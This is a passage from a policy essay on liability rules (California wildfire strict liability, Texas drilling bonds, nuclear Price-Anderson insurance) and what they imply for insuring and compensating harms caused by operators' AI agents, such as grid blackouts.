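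The link between a utility's equipment and a fire can be slight, though. *Ratepayer Impacts of Strict Liability and Inverse Condemnation* (2023), by the Public Advocates Office, the state body that represents utility customers, gives the example of a palm frond that blows into a power line from hundreds of feet away and starts a fire. The office says customers may have to pay in such cases even though the utility's actions did not cause the fire. That is too strong, because the live wire is still one of the causes, but the example shows how little the company may have done wrong.

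The California Supreme Court has never decided whether the rule applies to wildfires started by private utilities' power lines. In *City of Oroville v. Superior Court* (2019), it rejected a claim by dentists whose office had flooded with sewage, partly because they had not installed a required valve. Legal Planet suggests that a utility might use the case to argue that a homeowner's failure to clear brush broke the causal link between its line and the damage.

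### Who pays after a fire

In October 2017 a cluster of fires in Northern California killed more than 40 people, and investigators traced most of the major ones to PG&E's equipment. In November 2018 a worn part on an old PG&E transmission line started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people and destroyed nearly 19,000 buildings, most of them in the town of Paradise. PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, facing claims of up to $30 billion.

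Strict liability can't fully explain PG&E's bankruptcy, though critics often blame it. PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over the Camp Fire, so a negligence rule would presumably have made it pay for that fire too. Strict liability changes the result only when a company took reasonable care and its equipment started a fire anyway, or when victims can't prove that the company was negligent.

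After paying victims, a private utility in California may raise its prices to recover the damages only if the state's Public Utilities Commission decides that it managed its system prudently. Otherwise its shareholders bear the loss. In 2017 the commission refused to let San Diego Gas & Electric recover $379 million for fires in 2007. The courts had justified strict liability partly by a utility's ability to spread the loss, but the commission's decision prevented San Diego Gas & Electric from doing so. In January 2025, however, the commission let Edison recover about $1.6 billion for the 2017 Thomas fire and the mudslides that followed, roughly 60 percent of what it had asked for.

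A few months after PG&E's bankruptcy, the legislature created the Wildfire Fund to prevent another one. Legal Planet's *California Wonders if it is Doing Wildfire Risk All Wrong* explains that utilities were to contribute half of the fund's $21 billion and their customers the other half. After a large fire, the utility settles the claims and the fund reimburses it for the amount above roughly $1 billion. The commission then decides whether the utility was prudent. A company with a state safety certificate counts as prudent unless someone raises a serious doubt, in which case it must prove that it was. An imprudent company must repay the fund, but usually only up to 20 percent of its shareholders' investment in its network. This limit, about $4 billion for Edison, does not apply if the company consciously disregarded safety.

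The table shows how the cost of a $10 billion fire would fall on a company of Edison's size.

| Who pays | Prudent utility | Imprudent utility |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance, whose premiums customers pay | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Wildfire Fund, half of it customers' money | $9 billion | $5 billion |
| Shareholders, by repaying the fund | $0 | $4 billion |

Property owners are paid in both columns, so the rule is strict for them. For shareholders, the cost of a fire depends on fault, apart from their contribution to the fund, which is the same however careful the company is. In effect, shareholders face a negligence rule with a cap, which a regulator applies after the victims have been to court. We can therefore learn from California what strict liability does for victims, but not much about whether it makes companies more careful than negligence would.

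The Eaton fire soon tested the fund. It began in the hills above Altadena, near Los Angeles, on 7 January 2025, killed 19 people and destroyed more than 9,400 homes and businesses. Nineteen months later, county investigators reported that sparks from an idle Edison transmission tower had caused it, according to the Associated Press's *Utility's idle transmission tower caused 2025 Eaton fire that killed 19* (2026). Edison had already said that its equipment was probably involved, and had started a programme to pay victims who agreed not to sue. But it has claims against other agencies over the emergency response and the state of the vegetation, and its spokesperson said that "ignition is different from spread". Under the prudence test, Edison's shareholders could avoid billions in losses if the company took enough care in maintaining the disused tower, but homeowners can recover their property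 losses whether or not it did.

Legal Planet cites a UCLA estimate that all the Los Angeles fires that month caused between $95 billion and $164 billion in property and capital losses. Edison's lines were not the suspected cause of the other large fire, in Pacific Palisades, but the Eaton fire alone might exhaust the fund. In September 2025 the legislature passed SB 254, which adds as much as $18 billion, again split between customers and shareholders, and extends the customers' charge to 2045.

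If the state collects all of this, customers will have contributed $19.5 billion to the two rounds of funding. The three big utilities serve about 35 million people, so this comes to roughly $20 per person per year over 26 years, including what businesses pay. Customers pay far more for wildfire prevention and insurance. Between 2019 and 2023 the commission let the same companies collect $27 billion for these, or about $150 per person per year.

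### What the companies changed

By early 2025, Edison had replaced the bare wires on more than 6,000 miles of line with insulated ones, which are less likely to spark when a branch or another wire touches them. PG&E chose to bury some of its lines, which nearly eliminates the risk but costs several times as much per mile. Burying every overhead line in the state could cost more than $750 billion.

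PG&E also spent about $2.5 billion on clearing trees beyond the legal minimum, but dropped the programme in 2023 because adjusting the safety devices on lines in dangerous areas had proved cheaper and more effective. The adjusted devices cut the power within a tenth of a second of a fault. PG&E reported that in 2022 these lines started 68 percent fewer fires than their average for 2018 to 2020. This is the company's own comparison, and weather differs from year to year, but the reduction is large. However, a squirrel or a balloon touching a line can now black out a whole valley, and lines with the new settings had more than 2,000 unplanned outages in 2022.

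Fewer ignitions do not guarantee fewer disasters. Only about 10 percent of California's wildfires start with utility equipment, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office, but by 2019 power lines had caused at least 8 of the 20 most destructive. Strong wind can both break a line and spread the resulting fire. In 2021, after PG&E had left bankruptcy, a tree touching one of its lines started the Dixie fire, which destroyed more than 1,300 buildings. Companies had spent their money where fires had started before, and Edison's insulated wires did not help in the Eaton fire, which began on a tower that carried no customers' electricity.

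Legal Planet argues that the rule leads utilities to spend too much on their own lines, because they must pay for all the property damage if a fire starts there, however safely they operate. Clearing brush around houses might prevent more damage for less money, but it is mostly not the utility's job. The argument is plausible, though strict liability is only part of the reason. Customers pay for nearly all the prevention, while shareholders pay part of the cost of a fire if the company was imprudent, so the board has little reason to economise on prevention.

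The way regulators set prices makes this worse. A utility earns a profit on money it invests in new equipment, such as underground lines, but not on tree trimming or inspections. Before 2017, the rules also encouraged utilities to underspend on maintenance, because they could keep whatever was left of the approved budget. The legislature has since barred shareholders from earning their usual return on $5 billion of wildfire investment, and SB 254 added another $6 billion.

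### Separating liability from regulation and prosecution

Strict liability alone seems not to have been enough to make utilities careful, because PG&E still hadn't changed by 2017, eighteen years after the *Barham* ruling. In 2012 the commission required Edison and San Diego Gas & Electric to write fire prevention plans, but asked PG&E only to consider in good faith whether it needed one. PG&E decided that it didn't and sent in a six-page summary.

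San Diego Gas & Electric behaved differently under the same rule. After its equipment started fires in 2007 that destroyed more than 1,500 homes, it added weather stations, stronger poles and planned shut-offs. It did not cause another fire on that scale in the years when PG&E's lines were starting major fires in Northern California. The most likely explanation is that boards take a rare disaster seriously once they have had one. Strict liability may have made the next disaster more expensive, but PG&E's managers do not seem to have thought they would have to pay for it.

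After 2018, the legislature required yearly safety plans, set up an office to review them, and tied executives' pay to safety. PG&E was also on criminal probation for an earlier gas explosion, and the federal judge overseeing it questioned the company closely about trees and power lines. No study can cleanly separate the effect of liability from that of these measures, because all three big utilities faced most of them at the same time.

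PG&E's fine for the 84 deaths was about $3.5 million, while its settlements with fire victims, insurers and local governments came to $25.5 billion. The prospect of paying damages must have put far more financial pressure on the company than the fine did. But regulators turned that pressure into specific precautions and checked whether the companies took them. Liability and regulation are also linked, because a company needs its safety certificate to get the most favourable treatment from the Wildfire Fund.

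Utilities in Hawaii and Oregon, which did not have California's strict rule, were slower to adopt planned shut-offs. Hawaii's main electric company had no shut-off programme in August 2023, when one of its lines started the fire that killed about 100 people in Lahaina. In Oregon, a jury found in 2023 that PacifiCorp had been grossly negligent in leaving its lines on during a windstorm in 2020. These cases are a weak comparison, because California's companies had also had more fires to learn from. They do show that a utility can owe billions under a negligence rule.

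### Planned shut-offs and the harm they do

When forecasters expect dry wind, California's utilities switch off power lines in advance, sometimes for days, because a line that carries no electricity can't normally start a fire. In early October 2019 PG&E cut power to more than 700,000 homes and businesses, and later that month to more than 900,000. In the economic model of liability, the company was reducing its activity level at the most dangerous times, which strict liability should encourage.

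These shut-offs also cause harm, because they stop water pumps, traffic lights, phone masts and medical equipment. Michael Wara, an energy scholar at Stanford, estimated that the first one in October 2019 could have cost customers as much as $2.5 billion. A man in El Dorado County who depended on an oxygen machine died about twelve minutes after the power went off. The autopsy gave heart disease as the cause, so it is uncertain whether the shut-off played a part.

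PG&E gave customers about $86 million in bill credits for that shut-off, which is 3 or 4 percent of Wara's upper estimate. The commission later imposed a $106 million penalty on PG&E for mishandling the October shut-offs, mainly by warning customers poorly, but counted the credits towards it. Anthony Gantner, a customer, had already sued PG&E in December 2019 for $2.5 billion on behalf of everyone affected, arguing that the shut-offs were needed only because the company had neglected its lines. In *Gantner v. PG&E* (2023), California's Supreme Court held that state law barred the claim because it would interfere with the commission's supervision of shut-offs. PG&E therefore pays for fire damage but seldom for losses from the shut-offs that prevent fires. Tariffs usually give power companies similar protection after ordinary blackouts.

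Suppose a power line has a 1 in 200 chance of starting a fire on a windy day, and the fire would do $4 billion of damage. The expected harm is $20 million. Switching the line off would cost customers $50 million in lost business and spoiled food.

| Choice | Expected cost to the utility | Expected cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the line on | $20 million | $20 million |
| Switch it off | $0 | $50 million |

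The utility switches the line off, although this costs the public $30 million more than leaving it on. If it had to compensate customers for half their losses, a shut-off would cost it $25 million, so it would leave the line on.

The example leaves out deaths, and counting them would often change the answer. Few people in Paradise would have objected to a shut-off on the morning of the Camp Fire, and utilities that had to pay for the harm from shut-offs might hesitate on such a morning. Regulators have instead required the companies to weigh that harm and to use shut-offs as a last resort. This is sensible, but regulators review the decision afterwards, and the engineer making it knows which mistake would cost the company more.

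### The dispute in 2026

SB 254 also ordered a study of who should bear the cost of catastrophes. The California Earthquake Authority's *Enhancing California's Resiliency to Natural Catastrophes* (2026) went to the governor and the legislature on 7 April. According to Legal Planet, the report recommends amending the constitution so that inverse condemnation no longer applies to fires that utilities cause. Victims and insurers could still sue, but would have to prove fault.

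The Public Advocates Office had already argued for a rule based on prudent conduct. In its view, strict liability has turned electricity customers into "a de facto wildfire insurance fund". The office calls this system regressive because low-income families in cities with little fire risk help pay for expensive houses in the hills, and their share depends on how much electricity they use. It also expects a fault rule to cut financing costs, because investors who fear a huge claim want higher returns, which customers pay for. In 2019 the big utilities asked to raise their return on shareholders' money from about 10 percent to about 16 percent, which PG&E estimated would add 7 percent to household bills in its area. But the commission left returns near 10 percent after the state set up the Wildfire Fund, which reassured investors by providing a reliable source of money, with no change to the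 liability rule.

Another argument for negligence concerns property owners' incentives. The Legislative Analyst's Office points out that if owners and insurers bore more of the cost, they would have more reason to clear brush and install fire-resistant roofs. But utilities might take less care, depending on how well the state supervised them.

Survivors of the Los Angeles fires saw any reduction in liability as a rescue for companies that had burned their homes. Firehouse's *Utilities Threaten Action if CA Legislators Fail to Limit Liabilities for Wildfires* (2026) quotes a statement by Joy Chen, who leads the Every Fire Survivor's Network, that such companies "must be held accountable, not protected and enriched". Consumer Watchdog, a leading private consumer group, sided with the survivors and against the public body that speaks for electricity customers. The two organizations were defending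 different people. Under a negligence rule, a household that loses its home must prove what went wrong on a line that only the utility inspects, while millions of others save a little on their bills.

A fault rule would move the losses from electricity bills to insurance premiums and to people with too little insurance. For fires that a careful utility starts, this shift is the main effect of choosing between the rules, since the utility's shareholders should not have to pay under either one. Investors' fears have more to do with the uncertain prudence test and with a fund that could run out of money.

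Governor Gavin Newsom's plan in August 2026 would have capped some claims, raised the standard for certain lawsuits over emotional harm, and stopped insurers from suing utilities to recover what they had paid policyholders. He did not try to amend the constitution, which would have required a statewide vote. The plan found too little support, and in the last week of August Newsom and legislative leaders agreed on a weaker bill, SB 492. The Assembly adjourned on 1 September without voting on it.

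News reports disagree about whose bill this was because they treat two proposals as one. The headline of Austin's *California lawmakers stall Newsom's wildfire liability bill* (2026) assigns it to the governor, while the summary of CalMatters' *Wildfire liability bill dies without a vote on final day of session* (2026) describes it as a measure that Newsom and the utilities opposed. According to the fuller account in Lost Coast Outpost's *Wildfire Liability Bill Dies Without a Vote on Final Day of Session* (2026), Newsom negotiated SB 492 as a compromise after failing to get the plan he wanted. Walters (2026), in *Despite lame duck status, Newsom could take a final shot*, reports that Newsom praised it as "real progress for future fire victims" but said that it left the main problem unsolved.

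| | Newsom's original plan | SB 492 |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers' lawsuits against utilities | Banned | Still allowed |
| Survivors' compensation | Limits on some claims | No new limits, faster payment |
| Newsom | Proposed it | Negotiated it, but thought it too weak |
| PG&E and Edison | In favour | Against |
| Survivors' network, Consumer Watchdog and insurers | Against | Broadly in favour |
| Result | Dropped for lack of votes | No vote in the Assembly |

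SB 492 would also have stopped hedge funds from buying up insurers' claims, and barred bonuses for executives whose company's equipment started a fire that damaged or destroyed more than 500 buildings. Chen had called the bill a first step. The Assembly's speaker, Robert Rivas, said it did not yet deliver relief, accountability or meaningful reform (Austin, 2026, *California lawmakers' last-minute deal on compensation for wildfire victims falls apart*).

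Investors had hoped for much more than SB 492, which set no limit on liability. On Monday 31 August, while the bill was pending, PG&E's shares fell 20 percent and Edison's 23 percent, according to Claims Journal's *California Lawmakers Adjourn Without Voting on Wildfire Bill* (2026). They rose 6 and 8.9 percent on Tuesday, when the bill failed, but were still about 15 and 16 percent below Friday's close. The companies' chief executives put the utilities' combined loss in market value since the previous Thursday at $20 billion.

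Investors had priced in some chance of a shield and then lost it. Assembly member John Harabedian said the market had held "false expectations". The liability rule was the same on Monday as on Friday, so the fall does not measure what strict liability costs. Still, the size of the fall suggests that investors thought future fires could cost shareholders a great deal, despite the prudence test, the cap and the fund.

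The dispute continued into the autumn. Claims Journal's *Edison Pushing for Wildfire Liability Deal Before Lawmakers Depart* (2026) reports that Edison asked for a special session of the legislature, and that its chief executive said the uncertainty was adding hundreds of millions of dollars to debt costs, which customers pay. The rating agency Fitch had lowered its outlook for Edison's credit. On 3 November, Court's *LA Times Reports PG&E and Edison Have Secret Thanksgiving Surprise* (2026) publicised a newspaper report that PG&E had privately shown state senators a new proposal to limit liability. Court runs Consumer Watchdog and is a party to the dispute, but Edison's public campaign leaves little doubt that the companies wanted to try again to limit their liability.

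### What carries over to operators of AI

If an AI agent running a California power line started a fire, property owners could probably already claim compensation without proving fault. Under inverse condemnation, liability depends on what the utility's equipment did, regardless of whether a dispatcher or software was in control. The rule therefore doesn't favour manual control, unlike a rule that imposed strict liability only for AI.

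Cost recovery carries over less well. In the earlier example, strict liability stopped the grid company from using its agent, because paying for the remaining $2 million of harm a year would have turned a $1 million gain into a $1 million loss. But if a regulator lets a prudent company pass the $2 million on to customers, it keeps its gain and uses the agent, as it would under negligence. The company would give up the agent only if it had to bear more than half of the remaining harm itself. A legislature that wants strict liability to influence such decisions should limit how much of the damages even a careful utility can pass on to customers.

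The regulator would also have to decide, without a settled standard, what counts as prudent supervision of an AI agent. Victims are still better off under strict liability because they don't have to prove fault or wait for the regulator's answer. A specialist commission with access to the company's records is also better placed than most juries to decide the question.

Strict liability would affect the decisions of an operator without a monopoly, such as a payment company, more than a utility's, because a payment company that raises its fees to cover damages may lose customers to a competitor. It could also leave the market, which a power company with a duty to serve cannot easily do. City-owned services are at the other extreme. California has about 40 publicly owned electric utilities, and since they have no shareholders, their customers generally bear all the damages, as would the customers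 of a municipal water company that ran an AI agent. Liability would compensate the victims in these cases, but it would put pressure on managers only through voters, budgets and the risk to their own jobs.

Causation would be harder to prove with AI. A fire leaves burn patterns and damaged metal, neighbours photograph it, and public investigators publish a finding on the cause. Even with this evidence, the report on the Eaton fire took nineteen months. An AI agent's bad decision may leave only a log that the operator controls. A legislature that copied California's liability rule would do well to provide for public investigations too.

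The choice of liability rule should also take into account which harms the rule leaves out. California's utilities pay for fires but not for shut-offs, so they shut off more power than they would if they paid for both. If an operator had to pay for damage done by its AI agent but not for interruptions, it would have a similar reason to set the agent to cut off a district at the first sign of trouble. Making the operator pay even part of the cost of an unnecessary interruption would give it a reason to set the threshold for cutting off service more carefully.

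## Whether operators can pay: insurance, caps and the nuclear model

A court can order an operator to pay for a blackout, but victims cannot collect more than the operator and its insurers have. Wildfire claims of up to $30 billion drove PG&E into bankruptcy, and many organisations that run AI agents are much smaller. An operator that could never pay for a disaster may also take less care to prevent one, because it can lose no more than it has.

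### The judgment-proof problem

An operator is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay the damages it may owe. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes how this affects how much care is taken under each liability rule.

In the grid company example, a blackout costs other people $200 million. The independent check costs $1.5 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a blackout from 2 percent to 1 percent. The example assumes that victims can always prove what caused the blackout and whether the company was careless, and that the company will use its AI agent regardless. A is the value of the assets that victims can seize, in millions of dollars, up to 200.

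Under strict liability, the company loses A in every blackout its agent causes. The check lowers its expected yearly loss from 0.02A to 0.01A, so the company installs it if

0.01A ≥ 1.5, so A ≥ 150

Under negligence, a company with the check owes nothing, so the check saves it the whole 0.02A. It installs the check if

0.02A ≥ 1.5, so A ≥ 75

A company with $100 million would therefore install the check under negligence but not under strict liability. This advantage of negligence disappears if courts make a careless company pay only for the blackouts that the check would have prevented. The check then saves the company 0.01A under either rule, so the company would install it only if it had at least $150 million.

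*On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a reply to Shavell, finds that strict liability produces more care than negligence when care costs money and not just effort. Spending on care also leaves less for victims to seize, which makes care cheaper for a company that a disaster would bankrupt. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, points out that this second effect is weak for rare disasters. In the grid example, it lowers the strict liability threshold only from $150 million to $148.5 million. Trout works for an AI insurer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company.

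The company might also stop using the agent. If the agent saves it $2.5 million a year, as in the earlier example, the company's choice depends on its assets as follows.

| Company's assets | Choice under negligence | Choice under strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Below $75 million | Agent without the check | Agent without the check |
| $75 million to $125 million | Agent with the check | Agent without the check |
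| Above $125 million | Agent with the check | No agent |

The agent costs society $1.5 million a year without the check and $1 million with it. Negligence therefore works better than strict liability for companies in the middle row, but worse for the richer ones.

Companies can also arrange to have few assets for victims to claim. Boomhower (2015), in *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*, mentions several ways to do this, such as dissolving before the claims arrive. A grid company could put its AI agent into a subsidiary with $5 million in the bank. If a statute made "whoever runs the AI system" liable, victims might be able to sue only the subsidiary. A statute that made the electricity supplier liable would avoid this.

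### What compulsory insurance changes

A company has little reason to insure against damages it could never pay, but the law can require it to. Suppose a grid company with $50 million must buy $200 million of insurance, and its insurer charges the expected cost of claims. The premium is $4 million a year without the check and $2 million with it. The check costs $1.5 million and now saves the company $2 million, so the company installs it, and the victims of any blackout receive full compensation.

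This works only if the insurer can see whether the check is in place. If it can't, it must charge the same premium either way, and the company saves nothing by installing the check. The insurer will therefore expect the company to skip the check, and will charge $4 million. Shavell (2005) shows that insurance can then even reduce care. An uninsured company with $180 million would have installed the check to protect its own money, but it no longer has that reason once the insurer pays for everything.

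Even a premium that stays the same however careful the operator is can discourage a dangerous activity. A company that saves $2.5 million by using an agent will stop using it if insurance costs $4 million. The premium works like the tax on AI agents considered earlier, except that an insurer sets the premium and loses money if it is too low.

The law could instead require operators to hold a minimum level of assets, say $150 million, before using an autonomous agent. No insurer would then have to inspect their precautions. But the rule would exclude a small water company that would have been careful, and an operator with only the minimum could leave victims $50 million short after a $200 million blackout. Trout reports that the theory doesn't consistently favor either approach. Asset requirements may work better where a company mainly controls the chance of an accident, and insurance where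 it mainly controls the size. A grid company controls both, because it can check its agent's decisions and limit how many customers one decision can affect.

### The Texas insurance requirement

The best evidence on these questions comes from oil and gas drilling in Texas. About 5,300 companies produced oil or gas there in 2001, most of them with less than $1 million in yearly revenue. A blowout, in which drillers lose control of the pressure in a well, can cost tens of millions of dollars. Companies must also plug old wells with cement to protect groundwater, and a company that went bankrupt first could leave that job to the state.

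From 1991, Texas let producers with a clean record pay a "Good Guy Fee" of $100 a year instead of posting a bond, and most did. In 2001 the legislature required every producer to post a bond, and the rule took effect in March 2002. Almost all bought a surety bond, under which an insurer promises to pay the state if the company leaves pollution or unplugged wells behind.

A company with up to ten wells could post a bond of just $25,000. Insurers typically charged 1 to 2.5 percent of that amount each year ($250 to $625), but could charge 15 percent ($3,750) or more if a company was financially weak or had a poor safety record. Because the insurer could demand its money back from the company after paying the state, a bond preserves more of the incentive to be careful than ordinary insurance does.

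Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, measured the rule's effects using its staggered introduction in Texas. Each company had to comply when its yearly licence came up for renewal, and it could not choose the month. For a year, therefore, some companies operated with the new bond and others without it, for reasons unrelated to their safety. The table gives the main results from the paper's online appendix.

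| Outcome | Change after the requirement |
|---|---|
| Companies leaving the industry | Up by 5 to 7 percentage points in the first year, from about 10 percent |
| Output of the smaller 80 percent of companies | Down about 5 percent |
| Unplugged wells left per lease by departing companies | Down 65 percent |
| Violations of water protection rules | Down about 25 percent |
| Blowouts per active drilling rig | Down 69 percent |

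The smallest fifth of companies were the most likely to leave. About 28 percent of them left in the year the rule took effect, compared with 7 percent of the largest fifth. Production moved mostly to larger companies with better environmental records. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), violations fell among small drillers but hardly changed among large ones, as the theory predicts, because large companies already had enough to lose.

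The results for exits and output are the most reliable, because they use the staggered renewal dates. In other years, renewing a licence made no measurable difference to small companies' output. The figure for blowouts is less certain, because it comes from comparing the whole state before and after the law passed. When Boomhower used neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison, the estimated fall was 51 percent instead of 69 percent, so other changes may explain part of the drop.

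A $25,000 bond is tiny compared with the tens of millions a blowout can cost, yet it seems to have made a large difference. Much of the effect probably came from insurers charging risky companies more and driving some of them out of the market. The legislature got that benefit without having to estimate the worst possible accident. But victims of an expensive accident would still have found little money to compensate them, and small bonds are common elsewhere. Shih, Muehlenbachs and colleagues found in *Managing Environmental Liability* that the bonds required in 11 of 13 states did not cover the average cost of plugging an abandoned well.

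Companies can also transfer the liability to a company less able to pay. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) followed hundreds of thousands of oil and gas wells in four states, including Texas, from 1992 to 2023. About 8 percent changed hands in a typical year, and wells that earned little tended to go to smaller companies. According to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), non-producing wells that had changed hands were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years later. Some buyers may have been able to run old wells more cheaply, but the pattern also fits sellers who wanted to avoid the cost of plugging.

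The effects of a similar rule for AI would depend heavily on which activity it drove companies to give up. Another driller can take over a well later, but a town needs its water company every day. If the rule applied only to autonomous agents, a small water company that could not afford the premium could return to manual control and keep supplying water. But a rule for AI alone could again protect a manual method that is more dangerous than using AI.

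### How nuclear operators share the cost

A nuclear accident can cost more than any one company could pay. In 1957, when insurers and electricity companies were reluctant to take on that risk, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains the Act's current two-layer system for paying for an accident.

The first is ordinary insurance. Each site with a large reactor must carry the most that the market offers, currently $500 million. This is a lifetime total for the site, according to American Nuclear Insurers' *Insurance* page. A single pool of insurers sells the cover. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average 2025 premium for a site with one reactor at about $1.1 million.

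If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 large reactors covered by the scheme must contribute, whoever caused it. Each owes up to $158 million per reactor, plus a possible 5 percent surcharge. The two layers together total about $16.3 billion. The industry owes nothing above that, and Congress must decide whether to pay the rest. Owners pay at most $24.7 million per reactor a year, so collecting their full contributions would take more than six years.

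The American scheme and the international nuclear conventions both channel claims to the operator. Under the American version, often called economic channelling, a victim may still hold a supplier legally liable, but the operator's cover pays. The conventions use legal channelling, which makes only the operator liable. Most European nuclear countries belong to the Paris Convention of 1960 or the Vienna Convention of 1963.

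| | Price-Anderson Act | Paris and Vienna conventions |
|---|---|---|
| Who is liable | Operator or supplier, with the operator's cover paying for both | Operator only |
| Whether victims must prove fault | Depends on state law, but operators waive most defences after a severe release | No |
| Who pays | The site's insurer, then all owners of large reactors | The operator's insurer, with public money above that in many countries |
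| Limit | About $16.3 billion per accident | Varies by country |

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the minimum sums under the Paris Convention and its Brussels supplement as €700 million from the operator's cover, €500 million from the country concerned and €300 million from the member countries together. The conventions also impose nearly absolute liability. Under the current Paris rules, a natural disaster does not excuse the operator, although war still does.

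The United States belongs to neither convention. It joined the separate Convention on Supplementary Compensation, which would add about $57 million after a large American accident, very little compared with $16.3 billion.

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania shows how such a scheme can help victims. Insurers had money available by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave. They advanced living expenses to evacuated families and paid lost wages to more than 600 individuals and families. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, they paid about $71 million in total for claims and legal costs.

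The last lawsuits over the Three Mile Island accident ended only in 2003. Many people blamed the accident for their cancers, but courts rejected their claims because the plaintiffs lacked adequate evidence that they had received enough radiation. The waiver of defences would not have helped them, because it prevents operators from relying on defences such as lack of fault but still requires victims to prove causation. It also applies only to a release that the regulator declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", and the regulator decided that Three Mile Island was not one.

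For a power grid run by AI agents, channelling would give customers one defendant and let insurers concentrate on one policy. It would also relieve the developer of liability to victims, so the developer in the earlier example would have no reason to pay for its winter tests unless the grid company demanded them. Germany and Austria raised a similar objection during the Paris Convention negotiations, since channelling protects even a negligent supplier. The conventions generally let an operator recover from a supplier only if their contract says so. A large utility may be able to insist on such a term, but a small hospital probably could not.

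### Whether a cap is a subsidy

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) calls the nuclear scheme a successful precedent and proposes a version for AI. It would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Liability would be strict and capped, with compulsory insurance, and would fall only on the developers of frontier models. A utility would owe victims nothing for such an event, even if it had given its agent far too much freedom. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also called for nuclear-style insurance in a November 2025 interview with the Financial Times.

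Trout's main defence of the cap is that bankruptcy already limits what victims can collect. A grid company with $50 million can pay at most $50 million, however large its liability. If the law caps its liability at $150 million and requires it to insure up to that amount, victims can collect three times as much. Trout also argues that premiums would be prohibitive without a cap, and that raising the cap far beyond about $200 billion would reduce the use of AI without making anyone more careful.

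A liability cap does more harm when the operator could have paid more. Under strict liability, a grid company with $500 million would pay the full $200 million for a blackout, so the check saves it $2 million a year. A cap of $100 million halves that saving to $1 million, and the company no longer installs the check. Dari Mattiacci (2003) notes that a legal limit can make a company judgment-proof just as a lack of assets can. The European Parliament's 2020 caps, which totalled 3 million euros, would have made almost any utility judgment-proof.

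Critics of the Price-Anderson Act call its cap a subsidy because the nuclear industry pays for less insurance than its worst accidents would require, leaving taxpayers or victims to bear the rest. Media reports put the damage to the public from the 2011 Fukushima disaster above $90 billion, while the Congressional Research Service calculates a liability limit of $47.8 billion for a similar American accident involving three reactors. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025), which also draws on the nuclear scheme for AI, points out that a cap on liability does not limit the actual harm.

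The critics are right about the subsidy, but Trout is right that unlimited liability means little for a company that cannot pay. The best compromise is a cap well above operators' assets, with compulsory insurance up to that amount. In the grid example, the cap would have to be at least $150 million for the company to install the check. A shield like the one in Illinois's SB 3444 would have given developers the subsidy without guaranteeing victims any insurance money.

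No American nuclear accident has yet exhausted even the first layer of cover, so whether the industry's cap is high enough remains untested. The industry's safety record is not proof that limited liability leaves enough incentive for care, because federal inspectors also watch reactors closely and a meltdown ruins the owner's own plant. The regulator requires at least $1.06 billion of separate insurance to stabilise and clean up the site. An AI agent could black out a city without damaging any of the grid company's equipment, so the company's incentive to be careful depends more on its liability to others.

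The pooled layer gives reactor owners a reason to watch one another, since all of them pay for a serious accident at any reactor. AI operators could copy this advantage. The nuclear industry runs an inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. According to Trout, after one utility's managers ignored warnings, the institute sent the warnings to the utility's board, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. California's Wildfire Fund also pools money, but customers provide half of it, so the companies have less reason to inspect one another.

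### What insurers will cover

Compulsory insurance requires insurers willing to sell it. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. Berkley's proposed wording would exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no plans at that time to use its exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for much of the American market, published exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026.

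An exclusion of this kind could leave a hospital without cover if a patient is injured after an AI system misreads a record. American property and liability policies also exclude nuclear accidents, but Price-Anderson provides other cover. If a legislature made operators strictly liable for AI while their insurers excluded it, large utilities might be able to pay claims themselves, but small operators would have to risk bankruptcy or stop using AI. If the law also required operators to insure, any that could not find a policy would in effect be banned from using AI.

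Specialist insurers have begun to cover AI risks. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched cover through Lloyd's of London for claims arising when an AI system performs worse than expected, such as when a chatbot starts giving more wrong answers. Tran considers such losses relatively easy to insure because it is clear who suffered them and how large they were. Trout's employer has offered policies of up to $50 million for harm caused by AI agents.

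That is enough for most chatbot mistakes but not for a blackout. A grid company with $40 million of its own and $50 million of insurance could pay victims $90 million, or 45 percent of their losses. Even if its premium reflected its precautions exactly, the check would save the company and its insurer only 1 percent of $90 million, or $0.9 million a year, which is less than the $1.5 million the check costs.

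### When many operators run the same model

Insurance works best when accidents happen independently. Suppose an insurer covers 50 grid companies, each with the check in place and a 1 percent yearly chance of a $200 million blackout. It expects to pay $100 million a year and collects that much in premiums. If the blackouts are independent, the chance of three or more in one year is about 1.4 percent. An insurer with $400 million available, enough for two blackouts, could pay every claim in more than 98 years out of 100.

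Now suppose that all 50 companies run the same model, and that a single fault causes all the blackouts at once. The insurer still pays $100 million a year on average, but it now faces a 1 percent chance each year of owing $10 billion, which is a hundred years of premiums. If it has only $400 million, the companies are nearly as judgment-proof as before, even though each has a $200 million policy.

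Insurers worry more about one AI mistake that causes many losses at once than about a single large claim. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could bear a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not an AI supplier's mistake that caused 1,000 or 10,000 losses. In the CrowdStrike outage, one software supplier's mistake caused losses at many companies. Parametrix, which insures against cloud failures, estimated that the outage cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion and that insurance would cover only 10 to 20 percent of this.

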